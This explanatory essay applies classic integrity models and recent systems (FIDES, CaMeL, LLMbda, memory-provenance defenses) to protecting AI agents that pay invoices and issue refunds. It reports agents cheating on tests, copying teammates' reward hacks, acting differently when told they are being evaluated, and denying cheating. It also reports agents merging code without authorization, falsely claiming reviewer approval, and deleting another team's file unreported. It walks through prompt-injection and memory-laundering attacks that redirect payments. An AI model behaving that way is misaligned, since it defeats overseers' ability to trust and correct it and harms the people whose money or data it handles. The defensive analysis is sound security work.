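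For the shop, a refund waiting in a queue is inside the boundary, and money that has reached a customer's card is outside. The agent could approve refunds all day, and the shop would hold the payments until an employee reviewed the list in the evening. If 500 refunds of $80 each had appeared since lunch, the employee could cancel them, and the shop would not have to recover $40,000 from 500 people. But every customer would wait a few hours longer for a refund.

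The boundary also depends on what else the agent can reach. Deleting a database is reversible if the owner has a recent backup that the agent cannot reach. PocketOS stored backups with its database, where the agent could reach them.

Holding actions back also lets the system examine them together. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that investigates a computer failure. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and posts the summary to a team chat. Each call is routine, but together they may publish the key. Cordon makes the agent's changes in a temporary copy of the data and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It then checks the whole sequence, including which results came from which sources, before releasing anything. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every harmful outcome in time, while checks based on existing defenses stopped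 14. Chen and colleagues built their own versions of those defenses for the test, so the comparison may favor Cordon.

Delays create other problems. After the agent receives a reply that its action is queued, it may tell Maya that her money is on the way when an employee is about to cancel the refund. A queued action can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang note that someone may change a contact's details or withdraw an approval while a message is waiting, so the system has to check the message again before sending it.

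A job may also end with two irreversible actions, such as a payment and an email confirming it. If the payment goes through and the email fails, the system can't reverse the payment and may not be able to deliver the email. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no layer above the tools can guarantee that both actions happen or neither does. Atomix reports such cases to the operator, who must resolve them.

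## How can an agent act on text it should not trust?

Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Eastgate Paper has delivered $4,000 worth of paper, and an email arrives with an invoice for that amount. According to the invoice, Eastgate has changed banks and wants the payment sent to a new account. That may be true, or a thief may have broken into Eastgate's email to redirect the money. The agent has to read the email to process the invoice, but it can't tell who wrote it.

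Under Biba's low-water mark rule, reading the email lowers the agent's integrity level to that of the email. If the payment tool accepts only high-integrity requests, the agent can then no longer pay the thief or anyone else, including the electricity company. Clark and Wilson saw this difficulty in Biba's rules, and an agent that reads mail all day would run into it constantly.

Rule C5 allows the firm to act on the email without trusting it. A certified procedure, PayInvoice, takes the order number and amount from the invoice and compares them with the firm's records. It pays only if the order exists, the goods have arrived, the amount matches and nobody has already paid the invoice. It takes the account number from the supplier file and ignores the one in the email.

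| What the email contains | Agent under Biba's rule | PayInvoice |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine invoice | Cannot pay | Pays the account on file |
| A genuine order with a thief's account number | Cannot pay | Pays the account on file |
| A bill for goods nobody ordered | Cannot pay | Rejects it |
| A genuine change of bank | Cannot pay | Pays the old account until someone updates the file |

The last row shows the drawback of this protection. Someone has to update the supplier file through a separate procedure, for example after calling Eastgate at a number the firm already has. If an email were enough to change the file, the thief could send one email to change the account and another to collect the money.

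PayInvoice works because a programmer knew in advance what a valid invoice looks like. Two systems from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, are meant to protect agents whose jobs vary too much for a programmer to define valid input in advance.

### How FIDES labels what an agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which attaches a trust label and a secrecy label to the data an agent handles. The trust label is either "trusted" or "untrusted." The secrecy label can be "public," "secret," or a list of the people who may read the data.

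When the agent combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind, so a mix of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and a mix of public and secret data is secret. If the labels list who may read the data, only people on every list may read the result. For example, if Ann and Carla may read Eastgate's contract, and Carla and Ella may read the firm's price list, only Carla may read a summary of both.

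Labels spread in the same way. Costa and colleagues assume that anything in a conversation may have influenced the model's next response, so they give the response the combined label of the whole conversation. They give a tool's result the combined label of the request, its arguments and the data the tool read.

Before a tool runs, an ordinary program checks the labels against the tool's policy. The two basic policies are:

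- A tool with serious consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the request and all its arguments are trusted.
- A tool that sends data somewhere may run only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

The secrecy policy alone would not stop a planted instruction from triggering a payment, but it would limit what the instruction could leak.

With only these rules, an agent that had read Eastgate's email would be stuck, as it was under Biba's. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. It stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, to read the variable. That model's answer goes into another untrusted variable.

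Suppose Ann tells the agent to pay Eastgate for last week's paper and quote the invoice number. The job could go like this:

1. The planner fetches Eastgate's email, and FIDES hides the body in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for the invoice number, which goes into a second variable.
3. The planner gets the amount from the firm's order records and the account number from the supplier file, both of which are trusted.
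4. The planner requests the payment, with the hidden invoice number as the reference.

The email's text did not influence the decision to pay, so the request is trusted. The reference is still untrusted, but the firm can write a policy that requires only the account and amount to be trusted. If the planner used the account number from the email, FIDES would block the payment. FIDES would not check that the paper had arrived, so the payment tool would still need PayInvoice's other checks.

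For some jobs the planner needs information from the email, such as whether it contains an invoice. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block an untrusted sentence, because a single bit cannot carry a planted instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three with the checks on, but they inspected those three and found that none had succeeded.

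In the tests, every field that AgentDojo's attacks use had been marked as untrusted, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right. But a firm has to work out, without a list of the attacks, which fields a stranger can write to. The tests also left out the restricted answers, so they don't show how safe that exception is.

### How CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, also uses two models. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request, while a quarantined model with no tools handles untrusted data. *ToolFence* (2026) explains that a restricted interpreter runs this plan, which is a program in a Python-like language. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

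For the Eastgate bill, the program would fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the invoice number, look up the account and make the payment. Because the program is written before either model reads the email, a hidden sentence asking for the customer list cannot add a step. But if the program takes the account number from the email, the thief can redirect the money without adding a step. The policy check then has to catch the untrusted account number.

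In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how much protection planning first provides alone. In about two thirds of AgentDojo's banking tests, the attack needs a tool that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so it fails even without policy checks. They found an exception when a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that would run whichever tool the file called for, which gave control back to whoever had written the file.

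Policy checks stop such attacks but also block legitimate work. The table shows the share of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks that agents completed when not under attack. The first two rows come from Costa and colleagues and the other two from Garby and colleagues.

| Agent | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
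| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

With checks off, only the ordinary agent is undefended. CaMeL still separates planning from reading, so the drop from about 67 to 38 percent understates how much the whole design lowers performance. The figures are also imprecise, with margins of error above 20 points for CaMeL, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own agent.

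Another rerun, in *SecureClaw* (2026), covered all of AgentDojo. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The system that *SecureClaw* introduces completed 59 of the tasks but let four attacks through. Competitors ran this test too, and they had to adapt CaMeL's code to their setup. Still, both reruns are hard to reconcile with the statement in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that CaMeL maintains "comparable task performance."

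The checks are meant to block some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment, and the policy does not distinguish this from obeying a planted instruction. Other failures come from the model. GPT-4o sometimes confused FIDES's variables, and FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

### Where the parts come from

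The labels come from the military lattice. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places both systems in the tradition of Dorothy Denning's 1976 work on information flow, which Costa and colleagues also cite. FIDES puts untrusted data at the top of its lattice, alongside secret data. Sandhu said a single lattice arranged this way could enforce both Bell-LaPadula and Biba.

Both systems therefore track secrecy and integrity together. When the agent pays Eastgate, a single check can confirm that the account number is trusted and that Eastgate is allowed to read everything in the payment reference.

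The controlled ways of using untrusted data are closer to Clark and Wilson's model. A lattice alone can't confine the email to one approved route into a payment. FIDES adds such routes by accepting yes-or-no answers and setting different rules for different arguments. The trusted components of *APPA* (2026), a later system of the same general kind, include registered sanitizers and format checkers, which are much like the certified procedures that C5 requires for outside data. The resemblance may have arisen independently, since Costa and colleagues cite neither Clark and Wilson nor Biba.

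Labels protect an agent only if the software tracks them correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into fixed text. An account number from an email, for example, could lose its untrusted label this way.

They also found that a program can leak a secret by skipping a step. Suppose a program starts with two public values, "low" and "send," both set to true. If the firm's secret bank balance is above $50,000, the program sets "low" to false. If "low" is still true, it sets "send" to false. Finally, it emails an outsider if "send" is still true. When the balance is high, the program skips the step that would change "send," so CaMeL never marks "send" as secret and allows the email. The outsider who receives it can infer that the balance is above $50,000.

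To rule out such errors, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They gave a computer-checked proof that secret inputs cannot affect public results, although secret inputs may affect whether a program finishes.

### Endorsement

If labels could only become more restrictive, an agent would gradually lose the ability to do anything. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for when a result inherits restrictions from inputs that had no effect on it. For example, a newsletter the agent read in the morning could block an unrelated payment in the afternoon. *Sightline* reduces label creep by estimating which inputs contributed to each result. In its tests, an integrity policy that used these estimates blocked all 34 attack calls.

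Better tracking doesn't help when the agent's task depends on untrusted text. *SPA* (2026) gives a summary of an untrusted email the same low trust as the email, so having a model rephrase a planted instruction doesn't make it trusted. But then the agent can't use even a harmless summary for anything sensitive. Allowing that use requires a step called endorsement, which raises untrusted data to trusted status.

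Endorsement is the weak point because every later check treats the endorsed data as trusted. LLMbda makes endorsement an explicit command, so a reviewer can find each place where a program uses it. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data cannot cause secrets to leak, although it can let a thief's account number through.

One safeguard is to endorse only values from a short, fixed list. If the firm has eight suppliers, the quarantined model can pick one of the eight names. A thief who controls the email can influence that choice, but it carries only log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and every name leads to an account already on file. If the model could instead return any ten-digit account number, which carries about 33 bits, the thief could try to make it return his own.

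Even this safeguard is easy to program incorrectly. If a program first checks whether the untrusted name is on the list, everything it does based on the result depends on untrusted data, so endorsing the name afterwards has no effect in LLMbda. Garby and colleagues instead endorse a copy of the name, compare the copy with the list, and release it only if it matches an entry.

Their own test agent, Randori, did not have this restriction. Its planner could endorse any value, including account numbers, but had to write the endorsements into the program before the agent read any real data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with its checks always on. Without endorsement, completion fell from 75 to 62.5 percent with one other model and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent with another.

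Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The planner had endorsed whatever details the file contained. Without endorsement, the attack failed. Garby and colleagues report that the same kind of attack had succeeded against CaMeL in its creators' tests, and that CaMeL's creators had considered it outside the threats the system was meant to stop.

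The attacks' success rate is very low partly because only 423 of the 1,296 runs involved a plan that an attacker could plausibly have exploited. A thief would also choose the kind of task that failed, such as "pay the bill in this email".

Garby and colleagues argue that the user's request justifies the endorsement, since someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to trust the file. That is reasonable if the user wrote the file. But Ann may only want Eastgate to get its $4,000, without intending to trust the email about which account to pay.

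C5 sets a higher standard, under which a procedure that accepts any account number from an email would fail certification because the number might be a thief's. PayInvoice endorses the order number and amount only if they match the firm's records, and it never has to endorse an account number.

### When the text is the evidence

PayInvoice can ignore whatever the email says about bank accounts, but an agent that has to rank, summarize or assess texts must use them as evidence for its answer. Suppose an agent has to rank three suppliers' quotes for next year's paper. One quote includes the sentence "Purchasing experts regard us as the safest choice." That sentence may move the supplier to the top of the ranking, even though it isn't an instruction and doesn't change the price or delivery date.

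Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call protection against this "judgment integrity." In their definition, q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to read, and J(q, d) is its decision. An attacker makes a change δ to the material that should not affect the correct answer. Judgment integrity requires that, for every such change,

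J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where d ⊕ δ is the material with the attacker's change. In the example, the ranking should be the same with and without the boast.

A format check cannot detect whether the boast swayed the quarantined model. FIDES could force the model to answer with one of the three suppliers' names, but any of the three would pass the check. The answer carries less than two bits of information, yet it could decide a $400,000 contract. Limiting the size of an answer keeps out planted instructions, but it does not limit the harm when the answer is itself the decision.

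Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with summaries. An email could contain instructions for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, and FIDES would deliver that summary under a policy that allows untrusted text in the message. A manager who received it might conclude that there was nothing to report.

Qu and colleagues say CaMeL fully protects against planted instructions and forbidden data flows, which looks generous given the leaks that Garby and colleagues found. They say it gives no protection for judgment. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also lists manipulated output as a gap and suggests filtering it. A filter could catch an obviously strange answer, but a plausible ranking in the wrong order would look like any other ranking.

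The definition is hard to apply because someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant. "We have never missed a delivery" could be an empty boast or useful evidence about a supplier. A firm could test its agent by adding praise to suppliers' old quotes and seeing whether the rankings change. A change would reveal a problem, but an unchanged ranking would show only that the phrases the firm tried had no effect.

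Qu and colleagues think the property is worth defining even though nobody can yet guarantee it, because otherwise people may overlook the gap. Until someone can guarantee it, the firm can have an ordinary program compare prices and delivery dates, and treat the model's ranking as advice to the person who signs the contract.

### When the agent remembers the email

An agent with long-term memory can carry the Eastgate problem into later jobs. Suppose it reads the email and saves a note that Eastgate has changed banks. A month later, Ann asks it to pay Eastgate's next bill. The agent finds its own note, which no longer looks like something a stranger wrote, and uses the thief's account.

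*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this laundering and describes three ways it can happen. The agent may rewrite the text in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or the attacker may plant several copies that seem to confirm one another.

Louck's defense records each item's source when the agent stores it. Anything derived from an untrusted item stays untrusted, even if a trusted tool repeats it. Untrusted memory can determine an important detail of an action, such as which account to pay, only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm that detail or the user approves the specific action. Louck traces the ban on acting from untrusted memory to Biba, and the two-source rule to Clark and Wilson's separation of duty.

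The table shows test results for eight models. The first two columns of figures show how often attacks succeeded, and the last shows how often the agent could carry out a legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed.

| Defense | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Legitimate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging whether the content looks safe | 0% | 68% | 100% |
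| Tracing which items a note came from | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Louck's defense | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Louck also reports that a "CaMeL/Fides-style" defense did no better than having none. It was a simple rule that Louck wrote, and it assumed stored memory was clean, so the result does not show how CaMeL or FIDES would perform.

The attack success rates of zero follow from the design as long as the system labels each source correctly, because no wording can turn an email into a trusted source. The rate was also zero when Louck reproduced four published attacks, which had succeeded 38 percent of the time without a defense. In a separate test, the system still stopped every attack without the two-source rule, but task completion fell from 96 to 77 percent. The rule therefore mainly helps by letting the agent use outside information that trusted sources have confirmed.

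Two sources provide little protection if they depend on each other. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent trusted sources, attacks succeeded 67 percent of the time, and requiring a third source stopped the attacks. Two sources that relied on the same provider were just as easy to exploit unless the system counted them as one. For the Eastgate payment, the firm's supplier file and a confirmation from the bank would count as two sources, but two websites that copy their details from Eastgate's own system would count as one.

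If Eastgate really has changed banks, the supplier file still lists the old account, so the new one won't have both confirmations and the agent has to ask Ann. Her approval works once, for that account and amount, so nobody can substitute another account afterward. *Provable Authority* (2026) notes that European payment rules similarly tie an authentication code to a specific amount and payee. It also describes how hard it is to ensure that the system carries out what a person sees on the screen. Even an accurate screen doesn't show whether the new account belongs to Eastgate, so Ann still has to call the number on file.

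## Can AI agents hold separate duties?

The firm could replace the four people who handle its purchases with four agents. One would order goods, one would record deliveries, one would approve invoices and one would pay them. Each would have its own account and tools, so no account could complete a purchase alone. Whether this would stop a bill from Northside Paper depends on why the division worked among people. Carla and Dev had different responsibilities, each risked dismissal or prosecution, and they were unlikely to make the same mistake about a box of paper.

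### Four accounts, one model

If all four agents run the same language model, the firm has something like one clerk with four accounts, which Clark and Wilson tried to prevent by tying every account to a unique person. A clerk would remember what she did under each account, while one copy of the model has no record of what another did unless someone passes it on. But the copies have had the same training, so an invoice that misleads the approving agent may well mislead the paying agent too.

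Having a model review its own work in a new session doesn't seem to help much. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced the material, scored 28.6 out of 100 in a new session and 27.1 in the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score combines the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reported errors that match a planted one.

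Separate accounts are still useful because they limit what each agent can do. If a planted instruction takes over the ordering agent, it has no tool for making payments.

The firm also has to decide whether an agent counts as a separate user from the person it acts for. If Ann tells an agent to prepare a payment and then approves it herself, two accounts took part but only one person did. Clark and Wilson's partition model, which allows each user only one kind of step, would have to treat Ann and every agent acting for her as a single user. It would also have to cover agents that start other agents, because an ordering agent could otherwise approve its own orders by launching a helper and making it the approver. Only the people who maintain the permission lists should therefore assign roles.

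### Motives and punishment

The firm can imitate the conflicting motives of a buyer and a storekeeper by telling one agent to complete purchases and another to look for reasons to reject them. But neither agent loses anything if paper goes missing.

The firm can at least choose a strict model as the checker, but a model's strictness can vary with the type of work. In 2026, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested how well 18 models judged whether agents' work met stated requirements. It found that GPT-5.4 was strict about coding work and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive and accepted near matches. The firm would therefore have to test a checker on invoices before relying on it to check them strictly.

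Punishment is harder to reproduce for AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions, and cheating meant passing an automated check without doing the task properly. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so successfully. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

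Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent more cheating. After an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 percent of agents still cheated. In experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. The behavior also carried over to new problems, where 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had seen an empty record.

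These cheats spread just because other agents could see them, whereas a dishonest clerk has to approach a colleague and risk exposure. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The agents were copying a trick, however, which is not the same as conspiring to steal.

One remedy is to keep rejected work out of the records that other agents read. The audit log must still include that work, but agents can add to the log without reading it, as in Lipner's 1982 design. The log should also name the person responsible for each agent, since that person, unlike the agent, can be fired.

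### How often do two models make the same mistake?

Suppose the approving agent and the paying agent each miss 5 percent of bad payments. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. If the paying agent misses 60 percent of the bad payments that the approving agent missed, both miss 0.05 × 0.60 = 3 percent. Out of 10,000 bad payments, a firm that assumed independence would then expect 25 to get through, when the actual number is 300. The second agent still helps, because the first alone would let 500 through.

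*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

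That 60 percent covers only cases where both models failed, so it differs from the 60 percent in the payment example. It is more relevant to double entry. If two agents each read the amount on an invoice and a program compares the readings, the comparison catches every error except those where both agents misread the amount in the same way. Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that these matching misreadings could be a large share of the cases where both agents err.

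Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models fail on the same items. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models were wrong on 32 percent of items on average. The correlation between their errors, φ, averaged 0.39, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items. For two models with error rate p, the chance that one fails where the other has failed is

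p + φ(1 − p) = 0.32 + 0.39 × 0.68 ≈ 0.59

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independence predicted fewer than one. Kohli also calculated how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Buying models from different companies barely helped, since the average correlation between models' errors was 0.39 across companies and 0.44 within them. Panels of people were worth about four to six independent votes, although that estimate treated the people as interchangeable. If two payment checkers each missed 5 percent of bad payments and their errors had the same 0.39 correlation, about 2.1 percent of bad payments would get past both.

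The results from the benchmark of 18 models are more favorable. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 21 percent on coding work and 16 percent on research. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, each model repeated about a third of another's coding mistakes. The table compares this with the other results, using rates calculated from the published totals.

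| Second reviewer | Error rate on all items | Error rate where the first reviewer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Another model judging sentences (Kohli) | 32% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 after Claude Opus 4.6 (Song) | 57% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 again, in a new session (Song) | At least 75% | 91% |
| Another leading model judging coding work (2026 benchmark) | About 13% | About 34% |

In every row, the second reviewer did worse where the first had failed. This is partly because some items are hard for everyone, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall in the sentence test. Checking invoices may be more like the coding work, since a checker can compare them with records. A firm can test this by giving both agents the same set of invoices it knows are bad.

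In Song's test, two reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. The mixed pair may have found more partly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82.

Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A purchasing system can make better use of a lone dissenter than a vote does, by letting any agent's objection hold a payment until a person reviews it. But the nine models in Kohli's test disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and disagreement at that rate would send most of the work to people. The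 models were also unanimously wrong on 29 of the other 319 items.

A stronger check uses different evidence, as Wilson's group recommended in 1987 and the two-source rule for agent memory requires. An ordinary program that looks for a signed delivery record won't repeat a model's misreading of an invoice. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) split planning, approval, execution and audit among different components. This cut the success rate of attacks from 98.3 to 7.7 percent but also led the system to refuse 11.1 percent of harmless tasks.

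### Agents that write their own tools

Rule E4 keeps anyone who can certify a program from running it. A coding agent can write a program, decide that it is correct and run it within a minute. Suppose the shop asks its agent to clear 300 refunds and gives it write access to the refund records. IssueRefund handles one refund at a time, so the agent writes a faster program, BulkRefund. The new program doesn't check for earlier refunds, so some customers are refunded twice. The agent also wrote the tests, which pass because they omit the same check.

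Parker and Neumann's summary, which Katzke and Ruthberg published, adds that whoever programs an application should not be allowed to use it in production. BulkRefund breaks this rule as well as E4.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to look for such problems in 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection, 1.9 percent of sessions included a severe case of an agent weakening oversight or review without permission. Some agents merged changes into the main code without authorization, and some falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. The rate was 0.0 percent in sessions from Zhang's own organization, Transluce, so the public figure may not apply to every workplace.

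Independent review can restore the separation of duties. The agent writes BulkRefund and tries it in a sandbox on copies of the records. Someone else writes further tests, examines the code and adds that exact version to the permission list. If the agent changes a line, the new version needs a new review. The system should accept approval only from the reviewer's account, because an agent may wrongly report that the reviewer approved the program.

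Another agent could do a first review, but the mixed pair in Song's test missed 43 percent of the planted errors. A person should therefore make the final decision on a program that can change refund records, with a machine-checked proof where possible. A different model isn't always the better first reviewer. Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code, but every outside model scored higher than Claude on the tutorials. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

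Some scripts need less scrutiny. If BulkRefund only calls IssueRefund 300 times and has no other access to the records, IssueRefund still checks every payment and applies the daily limit. A mistake in BulkRefund could leave a customer without a refund, but it could not refund anyone more than they spent.

### Why an agent's report needs an outside check

When an agent reports that it has finished the refunds, the shop has no other evidence that it did. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of a task and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free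 up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

The rates differ widely. Those for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA's Ukrainian-language news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
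| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Choosing a model from the top of the table should greatly reduce the problem. But even at 0.8 percent, an agent would cheat in about 8 of every 1,000 runs, and its reports might not show which ones.

A low rate in a test may also understate the rate in real work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. This was one task in a quick study that peralice called very tentative. On other tasks, the model's descriptions of its solutions gave different numbers from the ones in its code.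 The descriptions looked honest, so peralice at first thought the grading program had wrongly flagged the model for cheating.

Asking the agent may not help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. The problem seems rarer in ordinary use. Zhang found that agents severely overstated their success in 1.8 percent of the public sessions and 0.1 percent of Transluce's.

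The shop checks refunds each night against the card processor's statement, without relying on the agent. The agent should not be able to change the statement or the program that makes the comparison. Before the agent starts work, another program could list the files in the shared storage that other teams are using, then confirm afterward that they are still there.

### A person as the second duty

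The firm could instead have Ella approve every payment that an agent prepares. Ella is a separate person who could lose her job, and she can walk to the storeroom. But people also make mistakes when they check agents' work. For the 2026 benchmark, human annotators judged the same cases as the models. The annotators scored 90.5 out of 100 on coding work, barely above GPT-5.4's 89.4, and 94.5 on research, just below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94.7.

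These people were skilled and had time. Labeling the 2,458 cases took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per case. At that rate, Ella would need 40 hours to review one day's 200 payments, so she will probably glance at most of them and click "approve."

The firm can test whether she is paying attention by adding known false invoices to her queue and counting how many she stops, canceling any she approves before money leaves the bank. If she stops 12 out of 20, she misses 40 percent of the false invoices. Her approval rate won't show this, because if only two of the 200 payments are bad, she can approve everything unread and still be right 99 percent of the time.

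Sending Ella fewer requests would help. If the firm referred only 6 percent of its payments to her, the same as the share of policy updates that needed approval in the Progent tests, she would have 12 a day to review. These could be payments to new suppliers or payments on which two checkers disagreed. At 12 minutes each, they would take her less than two and a half hours.

Ella also needs to see the original order and a delivery record that the agent cannot edit. If her screen shows only the agent's summary, "paper delivered, invoice matches," she will repeat the agent's mistakes however carefully she reads.
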